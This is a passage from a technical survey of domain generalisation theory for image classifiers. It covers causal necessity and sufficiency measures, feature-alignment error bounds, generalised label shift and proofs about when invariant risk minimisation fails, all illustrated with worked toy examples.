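The formal measure comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Let C be a feature with the value c when present and c̄ when absent, and let Y be the label. The expression do(C = c) means that someone sets the feature to c from outside and changes nothing else. The probability of sufficiency, PS, concerns cases with neither the feature nor the label, and is the share that would gain the label if one added the feature. The probability of necessity, PN, concerns cases with both, and is the share that would lose the label if one removed the feature. The probability of necessity and sufficiency is

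PNS = PS · P(C = c̄, Y ≠ y) + PN · P(C = c, Y = y).

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all cases that would have the label if the feature were present and would lack it if the feature were absent. The probability of sufficiency (PS) is undefined when no case lacks both the feature and the outcome, as *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes for a model of loan decisions.

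In Yang and colleagues' numerical examples, the probability of the label "cat" is 1 when cat feet are set to "present" and 0.5 when they are set to "absent". For pointed ears, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0. Feet therefore have a probability of sufficiency (PS) of 1 and a probability of necessity (PN) of 0.5, while ears have a PS of 0.5 and a PN of 1. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is 0.5 for both, so PNS alone can't be used to tell whether a feature lacks sufficiency or necessity.

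Nobody observes the same picture with and without a feature, so PNS normally requires more than data. Two conditions make it computable. Exogeneity means that setting the feature has the same effect on the label's probability as observing it: P(Y = y | do(C = c)) = P(Y = y | C = c), and likewise for c̄. Monotonicity means that the feature never works in both directions, giving the label to some cases and taking it from others. If both hold and the feature's presence favours the label, then

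PNS = P(Y = y | C = c) − P(Y = y | C = c̄).

In domain A, where the two animals are equally common, the formula gives 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93 for the neck detector and 0.53 − 0.33 = 0.20 for the texture detector. PNS thus distinguishes the two detectors here, where alignment and IRM penalise neither. A feature that is equally common in every class scores zero.

Being a giraffe gives an animal its long neck, but stretching a dog's neck would not turn it into a giraffe. So if Y is the animal's species, do(C = c) never changes Y, and every visible feature has a PNS of zero. The definition of PNS makes more sense if Y is the label a person assigns after looking at the picture. Yang and colleagues state that their framework does not cover cases where the label causes the features.

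### Training features for necessity and sufficiency

CaSN, Yang and colleagues' method, turns PNS into a training loss. One network computes the feature vector c of an image, and a second network computes an alternative c̄ that should lack the information that determines the image's label. Each network outputs the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and CaSN samples c and c̄ from these distributions.

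For one image, let SF be the probability that the head misclassifies c, and NC the probability that it still gives the correct label to c̄. Both should be low. With two classes and independent draws, c and c̄ get the same prediction if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of this is

M = (1 − SF) · NC + SF · (1 − NC) = SF + NC − 2 · SF · NC.

It follows that SF + NC = M + 2 · SF · NC, which is at most M + 2 · SF. CaSN can therefore keep the sum down by minimising M and SF, without a separate term for necessity. Its objective is

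minimise over the first network and the head, maximise over the second network: M + SF + λ · KL, subject to ‖c − c̄‖ > δ,

where M and SF are now averages over the training images and KL measures how far the two feature distributions are from fixed reference distributions.

The second network searches for an alternative that differs from c by more than δ but gets the same prediction, while the first network and the head are trained to prevent it from finding one. Yang and colleagues use eye size, which can be large, medium or small, to show why the worst case matters. For the label "cat", large eyes have a PNS of 1 when compared with small eyes but only 0.5 when compared with medium eyes. (Some intermediate probabilities in this example exceed 1, but the two results agree with the formula above.) The minimum distance δ excludes alternatives almost identical to c, which should not change the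 label. The method therefore assumes that features of different classes are at least δ apart.

A linear head gives the same label to everything on one side of a boundary, so there are always distant alternatives that leave the prediction unchanged. Whether the second network finds them depends on how tightly the reference distribution constrains it, so what counts as necessary in CaSN is partly a result of modelling choices.

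The objective addresses monotonicity through M, but exogeneity needs an assumption about how features, labels and domains are related, and Yang and colleagues offer three. The basic version assumes that, once c is known, the rest of the image gives no more information about the label. CaSN(mmd) assumes that features are independent of the domain and adds an alignment penalty. CaSN(irm) assumes that, once c is known, the domain gives no more information about the label, and adds an IRM penalty. The last two add class specificity to the invariance conditions of the previous section and have the same weaknesses. The alignment penalty in CaSN(mmd) is also cruder than MMD, because it averages the distance between features across domains without subtracting the distances within each domain. It reaches zero only when all images have the same features, so it also pulls the features of giraffes towards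 those of dogs.

Yang and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the risk in a new domain, calculated from the risk in the training domain. The bound includes a separate term for test data that the training distribution could never produce. If a model is trained only on photographs and tested on sketches, that term might cover nearly every test image, and the bound would guarantee very little.

Papers from 2026 apply PNS in other settings. *Counterfactual Feature Regularization for Expansion-Based Class-Incremental Learning* uses it for networks that learn new classes over time, and *Seeking Necessary and Sufficient Information from Multimodal Medical Data* uses it to train on several kinds of medical data together.

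### Replacing parts of the features

CaSN trains for necessity and sufficiency throughout. Cheng and Li (2026), in *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification*, instead train an ordinary classifier and then test parts of its features. Their method divides the feature vector into segments, which are blocks of coordinates, and proceeds as follows:

1. Train a head on all the segments with the ordinary classification loss.
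2. To test whether segment k is necessary, replace it with the same segment from another training image, drawn from all domains. NC is the share of images that the head still classifies correctly.
3. To test whether it is sufficient, keep segment k and replace all the others. SF is the share of images that the head now misclassifies.
4. Calculate both shares in each training domain, take the worst (highest) value of each, and score the segment as −SF − NC.
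5. Keep the few segments with the highest scores and train a new head on them alone.

Suppose one segment holds the texture detector and another the neck detector, and giraffes and dogs are equally common. The trained head would rely on the neck and be right 96.5% of the time. Replacing the texture doesn't change the head's predictions, so the texture's NC is 0.965. Keeping only the texture reduces accuracy to chance, so its SF is 0.5. The neck has an SF of 0.035 and an NC of 0.5. The method keeps the neck because it scores −0.535, compared with −1.465 for the texture. The neck's NC cannot fall much below 0.5 because about half of the replacements come from the same class.

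Cheng and Li also describe an optional term that rewards segments whose replacement leaves the prediction unchanged. This term works against the necessity test, which rewards segments whose replacement spoils the prediction. Within a single domain, the two terms cancel exactly if they have equal weight and the original classifier makes no mistakes.

The scores are meaningful only if each segment represents the same property in every domain. Cheng and Li point out that mixing the coordinates of the features and undoing the mixing in the head changes the segments, and therefore their scores, without changing any prediction. They propose using either an encoder trained to reconstruct its input images or a pre-trained network with sufficiently stable features, but neither guarantees that a segment will represent the neck.

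The necessity test can also discard useful features that are redundant in the training data. If one segment records a giraffe's neck and another its horns, the classification head may need only one of them to classify correctly. Replacing either segment then has little effect, so both score low on necessity. The horns would have been useful in a new domain where images often crop out the neck.

### When a class-shared feature does harm

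Miao and colleagues call class-shared features confounders. A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlated, and in their causal diagram class-shared features influence both the image and the label. But a texture that is equally common in every class is not correlated with the label, so an ideal classifier ignores it unless it is informative in combination with other features. For example, an animal's size in the picture and its distance from the camera may each be unrelated to its species, but together they indicate how large the animal is. The argument therefore needs a further premise to explain why class-shared features would mislead a classifier.

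DICS assumes that texture separates giraffes and dogs from the other classes in PACS but does little to separate them from each other. This explains why a network might rely on texture, but not why texture would make its predictions worse. In a hypothetical example, texture appears in 90% of giraffes, 80% of dogs and 5% of each remaining class, while a neck detector fires on 95% of giraffes and 2% of every other class. The example assumes that the classes are equally common and that the texture and neck detectors are independent within each class.

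Suppose a giraffe from a new domain has its coat visible but its neck outside the picture. An ideal classifier for the training data gives "dog" a probability of 73% and "giraffe" 4%, which is the mistake Miao and colleagues describe. Without the texture detector, the same classifier is still wrong, giving "giraffe" a probability below 1% and each of the other six classes about 16.5%. The missing neck causes the error, and the texture determines which wrong class gets the highest probability. If the classifier could detect that the neck was out of view and disregard the neck detector, the shared texture feature would help, because texture alone would give "giraffe" 46% and "dog" 41%.

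Partial discrimination causes an error by itself only if texture is a spurious feature, for instance if cartoonists draw texture on dogs but not on giraffes.

In an example from Yang and colleagues, every training image of a cat shows its feet, but some images in the new domain do not. Cat feet mark a single class, so the example shows the risk of depending on a class-specific feature that is not always present. Yang and colleagues also say that pointed ears, which cats share with foxes, are stable across domains but may not give enough accuracy. This limitation applies in the training domains as well as in new ones.

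Pooling domains with different class frequencies does not connect a feature with the label if the feature is equally common in every class and every domain. It can do so if the feature's frequency also differs between domains. Suppose giraffes make up 80% of photographs and 20% of sketches, dogs make up the rest, and texture is visible in 90% of photographs and 10% of sketches of either animal. In an equal mixture of the two domains, the probability of "giraffe" is 74% with the texture and 26% without it, even though texture does not distinguish the animals within either domain. Uneven class frequencies can also have an effect through marginal alignment, as in the earlier example where a strong penalty selected texture over the neck. DICS, CaSN and segment scoring do not use either argument.

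Cheng and Li's argument begins with stable features that contribute little or nothing to the prediction, such as traces of image processing. Their theoretical result instead concerns non-causal features whose relation to the label is assumed to vary across domains. Those are spurious features, which methods that look for invariance already aim to remove.

Unlike an ideal classifier, a trained network may also give weight to features that carry no information about the class. In *Feature Contamination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) analyse small two-layer networks trained by gradient descent and find that they learn features uncorrelated with the label along with the predictive ones, then fail when the distribution shifts. This is the only one of these premises under which a feature equally common in all classes can do harm. But the problem lies in how networks learn, and a loss that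 pushes classes apart does not necessarily correct it.

### Class-specific features can be spurious

Requiring features to be class-specific does not rule out spurious ones, such as the green pasture behind cows. Suppose 90% of cows and 10% of camels stand on pasture, and the two animals are equally common. The observational formula gives pasture a probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for "cow". Its true PNS is zero, because replacing the grass with sand does not change the animal. The formula is wrong here because pasture violates exogeneity, and the images and labels from one domain cannot reveal the violation.

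The class-specificity loss in DICS has the same limitation. It is in effect a second classification loss that compares an image with stored examples, and a similar background lowers it as readily as a similar animal. Segment scoring measures what the first head relies on. If that head recognises cows by their pasture, replacing the pasture segment spoils its predictions and keeping only that segment preserves them, so the segment scores well. Cheng and Li assume instead, in their proof sketch, that removing a non-causal segment preserves the predictions as long as the causal segments remain, which is true only if the head already relies mainly on the animal.

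These methods can only guard against spurious features by comparing domains. DICS does this through L_DI, CaSN through its optional penalties, and Cheng and Li through the worst score in any training domain. Comparing domains cannot reveal a spurious feature, such as a pasture background, that does not vary between the training domains, and such a feature can also pass the test for class specificity.

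## What proofs show about feature alignment

The theoretical case for feature alignment comes from domain adaptation. In 2007 Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on a classifier's error in the target domain. The learner has labels only for the source domain and picks its classifier from a set H. For every classifier in H,

target error ≤ source error + d + J.

J is the best joint error, the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one classifier in H achieves. The distance d measures how much disagreement within H can change between the domains. Two classifiers in H might give different labels to 5% of source images and to 30% of target images, a change of 0.25, and d is the largest such change over all pairs. (Some versions define d as twice this and then halve it in the bound.)

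The proof compares the learner's classifier with the one that achieves J. On target images, the learner's error rate is at most the best joint classifier's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate differs between target and source by at most d. On the source, they disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

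Zhao and colleagues describe this result as the foundation of many adaptation methods. The source error can be measured with source labels, and d can be estimated from unlabelled images from both domains, but computing J requires target labels. Applied to features instead of images, the bound suggests training an extractor that keeps both the source error and d small. DANN does roughly this, using its domain classifier as a proxy for d. This approach works only if J stays small as the extractor changes, and nothing in the objective ensures that.

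### Perfect alignment with reversed labels

Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which J does not stay small. Each "image" is a single number x.

- In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0. It belongs to class 1 if x > −1/2 and to class 0 otherwise.
- In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2. It belongs to class 1 if x < 3/2 and to class 0 otherwise.

The rule "class 1 between −1/2 and 3/2" makes no mistakes in either domain. Now let the feature extractor be

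h(x) = x + 1 for x ≤ 0, and h(x) = x − 1 for x > 0.

The features of both domains are then uniform between 0 and 1, so any distance between the two feature distributions is zero. But the upper half of that range is class 1 in the source and class 0 in the target. For instance, 0.75 comes from −0.25, which is class 1, and from 1.75, which is class 0. Any prediction for this value is right in one domain and wrong in the other. The same is true of every other value, so source error and target error sum to 1 for every head, and a head with no source error misclassifies every target point.

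The bound of Ben-David and colleagues still holds after the mapping, but it is now useless. Alignment removed the distance between the domains, which the learner could measure, but raised the joint error J, which it could not measure, from 0 to 1. The bound therefore guarantees only that the target error is at most 0 + 0 + 1, which is true of any classifier. In image classification, the same thing would happen if an extractor mapped sketched dogs to the same features as photographed giraffes.

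A different extractor would have avoided the problem. If h(x) = 2 − x for the target points, their features are again uniform between 0 and 1, but now the upper half is class 1 in both domains. The target error is 0 with this extractor and 1 with the original. Alignment therefore need not fail, but an objective made of source error and distance has the same value for both extractors, because both quantities are zero in each case.

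Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound of their own, which replaces J:

e_T ≤ e_S + d′ + min( E_S|f_S − f_T|, E_T|f_S − f_T| ).

Here e_S and e_T are the source and target errors, and d′ is a distance of the same kind as d. The labelling functions f_S and f_T give the probability of class 1 at each point in the source and in the target, and E_S and E_T average over source and target points. After the harmful mapping the two labelling functions disagree everywhere, so the last term is 1. This version doesn't depend on H, and it makes the cause of the failure explicit: P(Z) matched while P(Y|Z) did not. A learner without target labels cannot compute the new term either. (Zhao and colleagues claim that it is smaller than J for the original intervals when each classifier may mark only one interval as class 0. By their own definitions both come to 1/2.)

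### Lost information and missing overlap

Covariate shift is the assumption that an image has the same label probabilities in every domain. Under this assumption, Zhao and colleagues' labelling term is zero for images, but *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) points out that it can still be nonzero for features. When an extractor gives several images the same features z, P(Y|Z = z) is an average over those images, weighted by how common each is in the domain, so it can differ between domains.

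If an extractor keeps information about an animal's coat but discards information about its neck, a giraffe and a Dalmatian can have the same features. Each picture's correct label is still certain in every domain, but the probability of "giraffe" given those features is the share of giraffes among the spotted animals, which can be 90% in one domain and 20% in another. Only an invertible extractor, which never gives different images the same features, keeps P(Y|Z), the probability of a label given the extracted features, stable for every possible pair of domains. A feature shared by several classes therefore becomes unstable in this sense once the extractor discards the information that distinguishes those classes.

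Johansson and colleagues make the general point using the Ben-David bound. Fixing an extractor leaves only the classifiers that use its features. This restriction cannot increase the domain divergence d or reduce the joint error J. An extractor that reduces the source error and d may therefore raise J enough to increase the sum of all three.

They also give an example in which a perfect invariant feature exists but the learner cannot identify it. Points lie in a square from −1 to 1 in both coordinates, and a point belongs to class 1 if its second coordinate is positive. Source points fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and target points fill the other two. The extractor must keep one coordinate and discard the other. Each coordinate alone is uniform in both domains, so either choice gives perfect alignment. Either choice also allows zero source error if the head can predict class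 1 on either side of a threshold, because in the source the second coordinate is positive exactly where the first is negative. On the target, the rule learned on the second coordinate still makes no errors, while the rule learned on the first is wrong everywhere.

No method, whether or not it aligns features, could choose correctly from these data without a further assumption. Domain generalisation has the advantage that another labelled training domain could show that the first coordinate is the wrong choice. If points in that domain filled all four quarters, a classifier using the first coordinate would have a high classification loss there.

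Johansson and colleagues also object that alignment can be stricter than necessary. If the source contains every kind of image that occurs in the target, but in different proportions, a learner can estimate the target error by weighting each source image by p_T(x)/p_S(x), the ratio of its target density to its source density. This needs no alignment, although the estimate is noisy when some weights are very large. The source must cover the target, but the usual distances don't measure coverage. In one pair of constructed problems, MMD was larger where the source covered the target completely than where part of the target lay outside it.

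Their proposed substitute is the share of target points minus the share of source points that fall in the region where the source density is below a threshold and the target density is at least as high. With a threshold of 0.2, it was 0 for the problem with full coverage and 0.33 for the other.

Coverage is hard to satisfy in a collection such as PACS, because a sketch and a photograph are never the same image. An extractor can create overlap only by mapping sketches and photographs to the same features, which makes it non-invertible. This is harmless if it matches sketched giraffes with photographed giraffes, but nobody can confirm that it does without labels for the sketches.

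Nguyen and colleagues study this tension for domain generalisation. They measure what the features reveal about the label by mutual information, I(Y;Z), which is zero if features and labels are unrelated. For two equally common classes it is one bit if the features determine the label. They prove that I(Y;Z) in the unseen domain is at least as large as each of these:

- I(Y;Z) in a training domain, minus a loss that grows with K, the discrepancy between the two domains' joint distributions of features and labels.
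- I(Y;X) in the unseen domain, which is the information in the images themselves, minus a loss that grows with R, the error a decoder makes when it rebuilds those images from their features.

Features can therefore remain informative either because they behave as they did in training or because they retain nearly everything in the image, so Nguyen and colleagues add a reconstruction loss to the usual classification loss and alignment penalty. They also say that no extractor can minimize K and R together, but their proof shows only that the lowest attainable K never rises as the permitted R grows, and that the curve relating them is convex. A curve that is zero everywhere meets both conditions, so the proof doesn't rule out minimizing both. The two do conflict when domains look different, because features that let a decoder rebuild a picture also reveal whether it was a sketch or a photograph.

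Mutual information is also only a proxy for accuracy, as they acknowledge. After the harmful mapping in the interval example, the features determine the class of every target point, so I(Y;Z) is a full bit, but a head trained on the source misclassifies all of them. A reconstruction loss may keep information about the giraffe's neck in the features, but it doesn't make the head use that information.

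### A lower bound when class frequencies differ

The intervals have the same class frequencies in both domains. Zhao and colleagues prove that when the frequencies differ between domains, aligning P(Z) causes a more general harm, whatever the extractor and head. Their proof uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with an equal mixture of both. Measured in bits, it is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Let D be its square root, which obeys the triangle inequality, and let Ŷ be the predicted label.

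1. The head computes its predictions from the features, and no such computation can make two distributions easier to tell apart. Hence D(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) ≤ D(Z_S, Z_T).
2. By the triangle inequality, D(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ D(Y_S, Ŷ_S) + D(Ŷ_S, Ŷ_T) + D(Ŷ_T, Y_T).
3. With two classes, a classifier with error e predicts each class at most e too often or too rarely, from which it follows that D(Y, Ŷ) ≤ √e.
4. Together these give D(Y_S, Y_T) ≤ D(Z_S, Z_T) + √e_S + √e_T.
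5. Since (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b), the errors satisfy

e_S + e_T ≥ ½ · [ D(Y_S, Y_T) − D(Z_S, Z_T) ]²

whenever the difference in brackets is not negative.

If the classes split 50/50 in the source and 90/10 in the target, their equal mixture is 70/30. The two splits diverge from this mixture by 0.126 and 0.168 bits, and the average, 0.147, is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the features are perfectly aligned, D(Z_S, Z_T) is zero, so the source and target errors sum to at least half of 0.147, or about 0.07.

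This result is weak for such a large difference in class frequencies, and a more direct argument gives a much stronger lower bound. If the features are perfectly aligned, the head predicts class 1 equally often in both domains, say with frequency q. The source error is then at least |0.5 − q| and the target error at least |0.9 − q|, so they sum to at least 0.4. The classifier in Arjovsky and colleagues' example, which makes no errors on the source, can reach exactly 0.4. If alignment is only partial, the bound falls by at most the total variation distance between the two feature distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of features.

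In the invented domains A and B, giraffes make up 50% and 80% of the images. By the same argument, perfect marginal alignment would make the errors on the two domains sum to at least 0.3. That is almost four times the total for the neck detector without any alignment, which has errors of 0.035 and 0.044, or 0.079 in total.

Zhao and colleagues prove a lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors. When the sum is well above this bound, both errors can fall together, so the bound does not establish their conclusion that, under label shift, reducing the distance between source and target features and the source error "will only increase the target error". Experiments, such as those with handwritten digits in the same paper, are needed to show how close trained networks come to the bound.

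Alignment can fail even when the lower bound on error is low. Zhao and colleagues note that their bound is zero in the interval example, because the two domains have the same class frequencies, yet the source and target errors sum to 1. Label shift and reversed labels are separate causes of failure, and the bound accounts only for label shift. Using separate extractors for the source and target does not avoid the bound, since the proof depends only on the resulting feature distributions.

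### Generalised label shift as a repair

Tachet des Combes, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, extend the lower bound to any number of classes and to a method whose domain classifier receives the head's predictions along with the features. As a remedy, they propose aligning features to satisfy generalised label shift, which means that P(Z|Y) is the same in the source and the target. This is class-conditional alignment with the target included. Ordinary label shift requires the class-conditional distribution of the images themselves to match, which is not possible between photographs and sketches.

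The new condition is compatible with accurate classification. A feature that simply recorded the true label would satisfy it whatever the class frequencies. The condition also gives a guarantee. If it holds, a head makes errors at the same rate in each class in both domains, and only the mix of classes changes. Both overall errors are then at most B, the highest error rate in any single class in the source, so

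e_S + e_T ≤ 2B.

A constant extractor and the giraffe's coat texture also satisfy the condition, but B is higher for them than for a useful feature. The neck detector misses 5% of giraffes and fires on 2% of dogs, so B is 0.05 and the errors sum to at most 0.10. If the head instead labels every animal with visible texture a giraffe, it is wrong about 80% of dogs, so B is 0.8 and the bound of 1.6 is too loose to be useful. Class-conditional alignment ensures that error rates carry over between domains, but how low they are depends on how well the features separate the classes.

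Tachet des Combes and colleagues also allow for imperfect alignment. With k classes,

|e_S − e_T| ≤ (difference in class frequencies) · B + 2(k − 1) · Δ,

where the difference in class frequencies adds up the absolute differences over all classes, and Δ is the largest change between domains in how often the head mistakes one particular class for another. With the seven classes of PACS the factor before Δ is 12. If sketching made the head mistake giraffes for dogs one percentage point more often, and changed no other confusion by more than that, the bound would still allow the overall error to rise by twelve points.

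Without target labels, the learner cannot match P(Z|Y) directly. Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead weight each source image of class y by P_T(y)/P_S(y) and align the target's features with the weighted source features. For A and B, the weights are 1.6 for giraffes and 0.4 for dogs. The neck detector's weighted rate in A is 1.6 · 0.5 · 0.95 + 0.4 · 0.5 · 0.02 = 0.764, which equals its rate in B, so the better feature no longer incurs the penalty that marginal alignment imposed.

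The learner can estimate the weights without target labels. It tabulates how often the head predicts each class for source images of each true class, counts the head's predictions on the target, and solves for the class frequencies that would produce those counts. This is somewhat circular, because the calculation is correct only if generalised label shift already holds, and the method uses the weights to bring that shift about.

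Matching the reweighted features is necessary for generalised label shift but not sufficient. In the interval example, all the weights are 1 and the features match perfectly, but the classes are swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove sufficiency if the feature space can also be divided into one region per class, with every image from both domains in the region of its own class. This assumption rules out the swap, but it also implies that a perfect classifier exists for both domains. Reweighting therefore corrects for label shift but does not solve the problem of reversed labels.

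### When the target is never seen

The bounds still hold in domain generalisation because they apply to any two domains, whether or not the learner has seen both. But without images from the unseen domain, the learner cannot estimate or minimise d for that domain, or calculate class weights.

Labels in every training domain help because the learner can count class frequencies directly, and a reversal between training domains would raise the training loss. If both intervals were labelled training domains, the harmful mapping would leave every head with an average error of one half, so the learner would not select it. However, nothing prevents a reversal in a third domain outside the training set.

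Galstyan and colleagues prove that if a classifier makes no errors on the training domains, and P(Z|Y) is the same across all domains, *including the test domain*, then the classifier makes no errors on the test domain.

The proof is the same for any class y, such as giraffes. Zero training error means that the head predicts "giraffe" with probability 1 for the features of a giraffe from a training domain. By assumption, giraffes in the test domain have the same distribution of features, so the head also predicts "giraffe" for them with probability 1. Since this holds for every class, the test error is zero too. Galstyan and colleagues assume equal class frequencies throughout their paper, but the proof holds without this assumption, provided that every test class also occurs in training. If the training error isn't zero, the same reasoning shows that each class has the same error rate in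 the test domain as in training, as under generalised label shift.

They also prove that if features are marginally aligned, meaning P(Z) is the same in all domains, and one head classifies every domain perfectly, then P(Z|Y) is the same in all domains too. This is because the features of class y are the part of P(Z) that the head labels y, and neither P(Z) nor the head changes between domains. The probability of that part is the frequency of class y, so it must also be the same in every domain. When class frequencies differ, therefore, no head can classify every domain perfectly from marginally aligned features. The result agrees with the lower bound of Zhao and colleagues but does not quantify the error.

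The positive result implies that a coat texture shared by giraffes and dogs does no harm if the head separates the two animals without error in training and class-conditional alignment extends to the new domain. This holds however much of the texture remains in the features. A failure therefore requires either training errors in some class or a change in P(Z|Y) in the new domain. Sketches that crop out the neck cause such a change by altering how often the neck detector fires on giraffes. A loss that pushes classes apart may reduce the training errors, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to make P(Z|Y) more stable.

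The theorem's main weakness is that its premise covers the unseen domain, so training data cannot verify it. The premise already contains most of the conclusion. Invariance is also not necessary, because a single boundary can separate the classes in every domain even when the domains' features occupy different regions, as Galstyan and colleagues illustrate.

Yeom, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions*, replace the all-or-nothing premise with a bound for the case in which class frequencies and class appearance both change. They hold out one domain i and compare it with the mixture of the others, written −i:

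R_i ≤ R₋ᵢ + Σ_c |π_i(c) − π₋ᵢ(c)| · R₋ᵢ,c + L · Σ_c π_i(c) · W(P_i,c, P₋ᵢ,c).

R is the average loss, π(c) the frequency of class c, and R₋ᵢ,c the average loss on class c in the mixture. W, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance that the features of class c in the mixture must move to match those in domain i. L limits how quickly the loss can change as a feature moves. The proof divides the difference in loss into a part due to the class frequencies and a part due to the features within each class, then bounds each part.

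In the bound, the effect of label shift depends on the model's loss on each class. For the neck detector, with A as the mixture, B as the held-out domain and error rate as the loss, the frequency term is 0.3 · 0.05 + 0.3 · 0.02 = 0.021, and the Wasserstein term is zero. Label shift has little effect if every class has a low loss and P(Z|Y) is stable. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' lower bound, which becomes large only when an extractor forces P(Z) to match despite different class frequencies.

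Yeom and colleagues then try to show that a practical training loss controls the Wasserstein term. Their alignment loss pulls each feature towards the centres of its class in the other domains and away from the centres of other classes. They prove that the Wasserstein term, before multiplication by L, is at most the sum of this loss, the spread of features around their class centres, and the diameter of the feature space. But no Wasserstein distance can exceed that diameter, so the inequality would hold for any non-negative loss, even one unrelated to alignment. It therefore gives no reason to expect that reducing this loss brings the domains closer.

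Their evidence for the link is empirical. Every ten steps on VLCS, they recorded the alignment loss on the held-out domain and the gap between that domain's error and the training error, and found a correlation of 0.69. Successive measurements from the same training run are not independent, so their very small p-value overstates the evidence. A learner also could not compute this alignment loss for a domain it had never seen.

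For a domain outside the training collection, their bound adds L times the Wasserstein distance between that domain and a mixture of the training domains. The mixture can be the one closest to the new domain, but the distance remains unknown. If sketches lie far from every mixture of photographs, paintings and cartoons, the bound permits a large error on them even when every measurable term is close to zero.

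## What proofs show about invariant risk minimisation

The argument for invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is that a classifier head that is optimal in every training domain should also be optimal in unseen domains, so a low training loss should carry over to them. Most of the proofs concern whether this is true.

### The linear guarantee

Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear regression, where the label Y is a number. In their model,

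Y = γ · Z₁ + ε and X = S(Z₁, Z₂).

Z₁ contains the stable features, whose relation γ to the label is the same in every domain. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains the other features, which may be correlated with Z₁ and ε in any way. A linear map S mixes Z₁ and Z₂ into an input X with d coordinates, and another linear map can recover Z₁ from X. Ordinary regression will use Z₂ if it carries information about ε, and will fail when the relation between Z₂ and ε changes.

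Suppose a learner finds a linear feature extractor of rank r, meaning that its output varies in r independent directions, and one head is optimal on those features in every training domain. The theorem states that this head is then optimal in every domain the model allows, if there are more than

d − r + d/r

training domains and they are diverse enough. Two random halves of one dataset would not count as diverse. Each sufficiently different domain removes one degree of freedom from the set of possible solutions.

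*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) restates the theorem for r = 1, which corresponds to the fixed head of IRMv1, the practical version of IRM. The theorem then requires at least 2d domains. If X were the 2,048 features of a frozen ResNet-50, it would require at least 4,096 domains, while PACS has three for training.

### Too few training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that the rank r is not connected to the objective that IRM minimises, so the theorem guarantees nothing about IRM's solution. They analyse classification instead. In their model, the label y is 1 or −1, with the same class frequencies in every domain. The invariant features z_c are normally distributed with mean y·μ_c and variance σ_c² in every domain. The environmental features z_e have mean y·μ_e and variance σ_e², which can both change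 between domains. An image is a function of z_c and z_e, and both can in principle be recovered from it. They assume unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling error.

When that function is linear, success depends on whether the number of training domains E exceeds the number of environmental features d_e.

- If E > d_e, every linear extractor that satisfies IRM with a nonzero head ignores z_e, apart from degenerate cases.
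- If E ≤ d_e and the domains' mean vectors are linearly independent, some extractor uses z_e, satisfies IRM and has a lower training loss than the best predictor based on z_c alone. IRM prefers it for that reason.

The proof of the second part requires a combination p·z_e whose mean is the same multiple, m, of its variance in every training domain: p·μ_e = σ_e²·m, where p has length 1. The best weight for this combination is 2m in every domain, so it passes IRM's test even if each environmental feature fails it on its own.

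In an invented example, cows (y = 1) and camels (y = −1) are equally common, and the environmental features are green ground and overcast sky, both with variance 1. Their means for cows are (2, 0) in the first domain and (0, 2) in the second. The best weight for green ground is therefore 4 in the first domain and 0 in the second, while the best weight for overcast sky is 0 in the first and 4 in the second. But the sum of the two features, divided by √2, has mean 1.41 for cows and variance 1 in both domains, so its best weight is the same in both.

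Let animal shape be an invariant feature with mean 1 for cows and variance 1. Shape alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time, the combination of ground and sky 92.1%, and all three together 95.8%. IRM therefore uses all three. In a new domain where green ground goes with camels to the same degree and the sky is uninformative, that classifier is right only 28.2% of the time, while shape alone would still be right 84.1%.

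A third training domain with means (1, 0) would have ruled out the combination, because the combination's mean there is only 0.71. A domain with means (1, 1), which is one of the degenerate cases, would not have ruled it out, because the combination's mean there is again 1.41.

If the data have 10 invariant features, 90 environmental features and no other dimensions, Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem requires more than 100 domains for an extractor of rank 10, and Rosenfeld and colleagues' theorem requires more than 90. The usual image collections have three to five domains. It's hard to say how many environmental features a photograph has, but the number seems likely to be more than five.

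### Nonlinear extractors

Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a different failure for nonlinear features, which a neural network can compute. They draw a ball around each training domain's mean environmental features, large enough to contain nearly all of that domain's images. The extractor outputs only z_c inside the balls and both z_c and z_e outside them. The head is the one ERM would choose.

The share of training images outside the balls is at most

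p = exp(−d_e · min(a, a²)/8),

where a > 0 sets their size. With 100 environmental features and a = 1, this is about four images in a million. The IRM penalty is of order p², so this extractor looks almost perfectly invariant in training. But if a new domain lies far enough from the training domains, nearly all its images fall outside the balls, and the classifier behaves like ERM. If the environmental features' relation to the label is also strongly reversed there, the error exceeds 97.5%, less a term that shrinks with distance.

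The proof shows that this extractor exists and scores well on the IRM objective, but not that gradient descent would find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* notes that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the extractor can memorise them. Sketches and photographs meet that condition.

Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the result to V-REx and similar objectives. The result applies equally to alignment, because the extractor outputs only z_c for almost every training image and z_c has the same distribution in every domain. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the problem would disappear if the training domains covered all possible domains, but then ERM should generalise too.

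### A zero penalty without invariance

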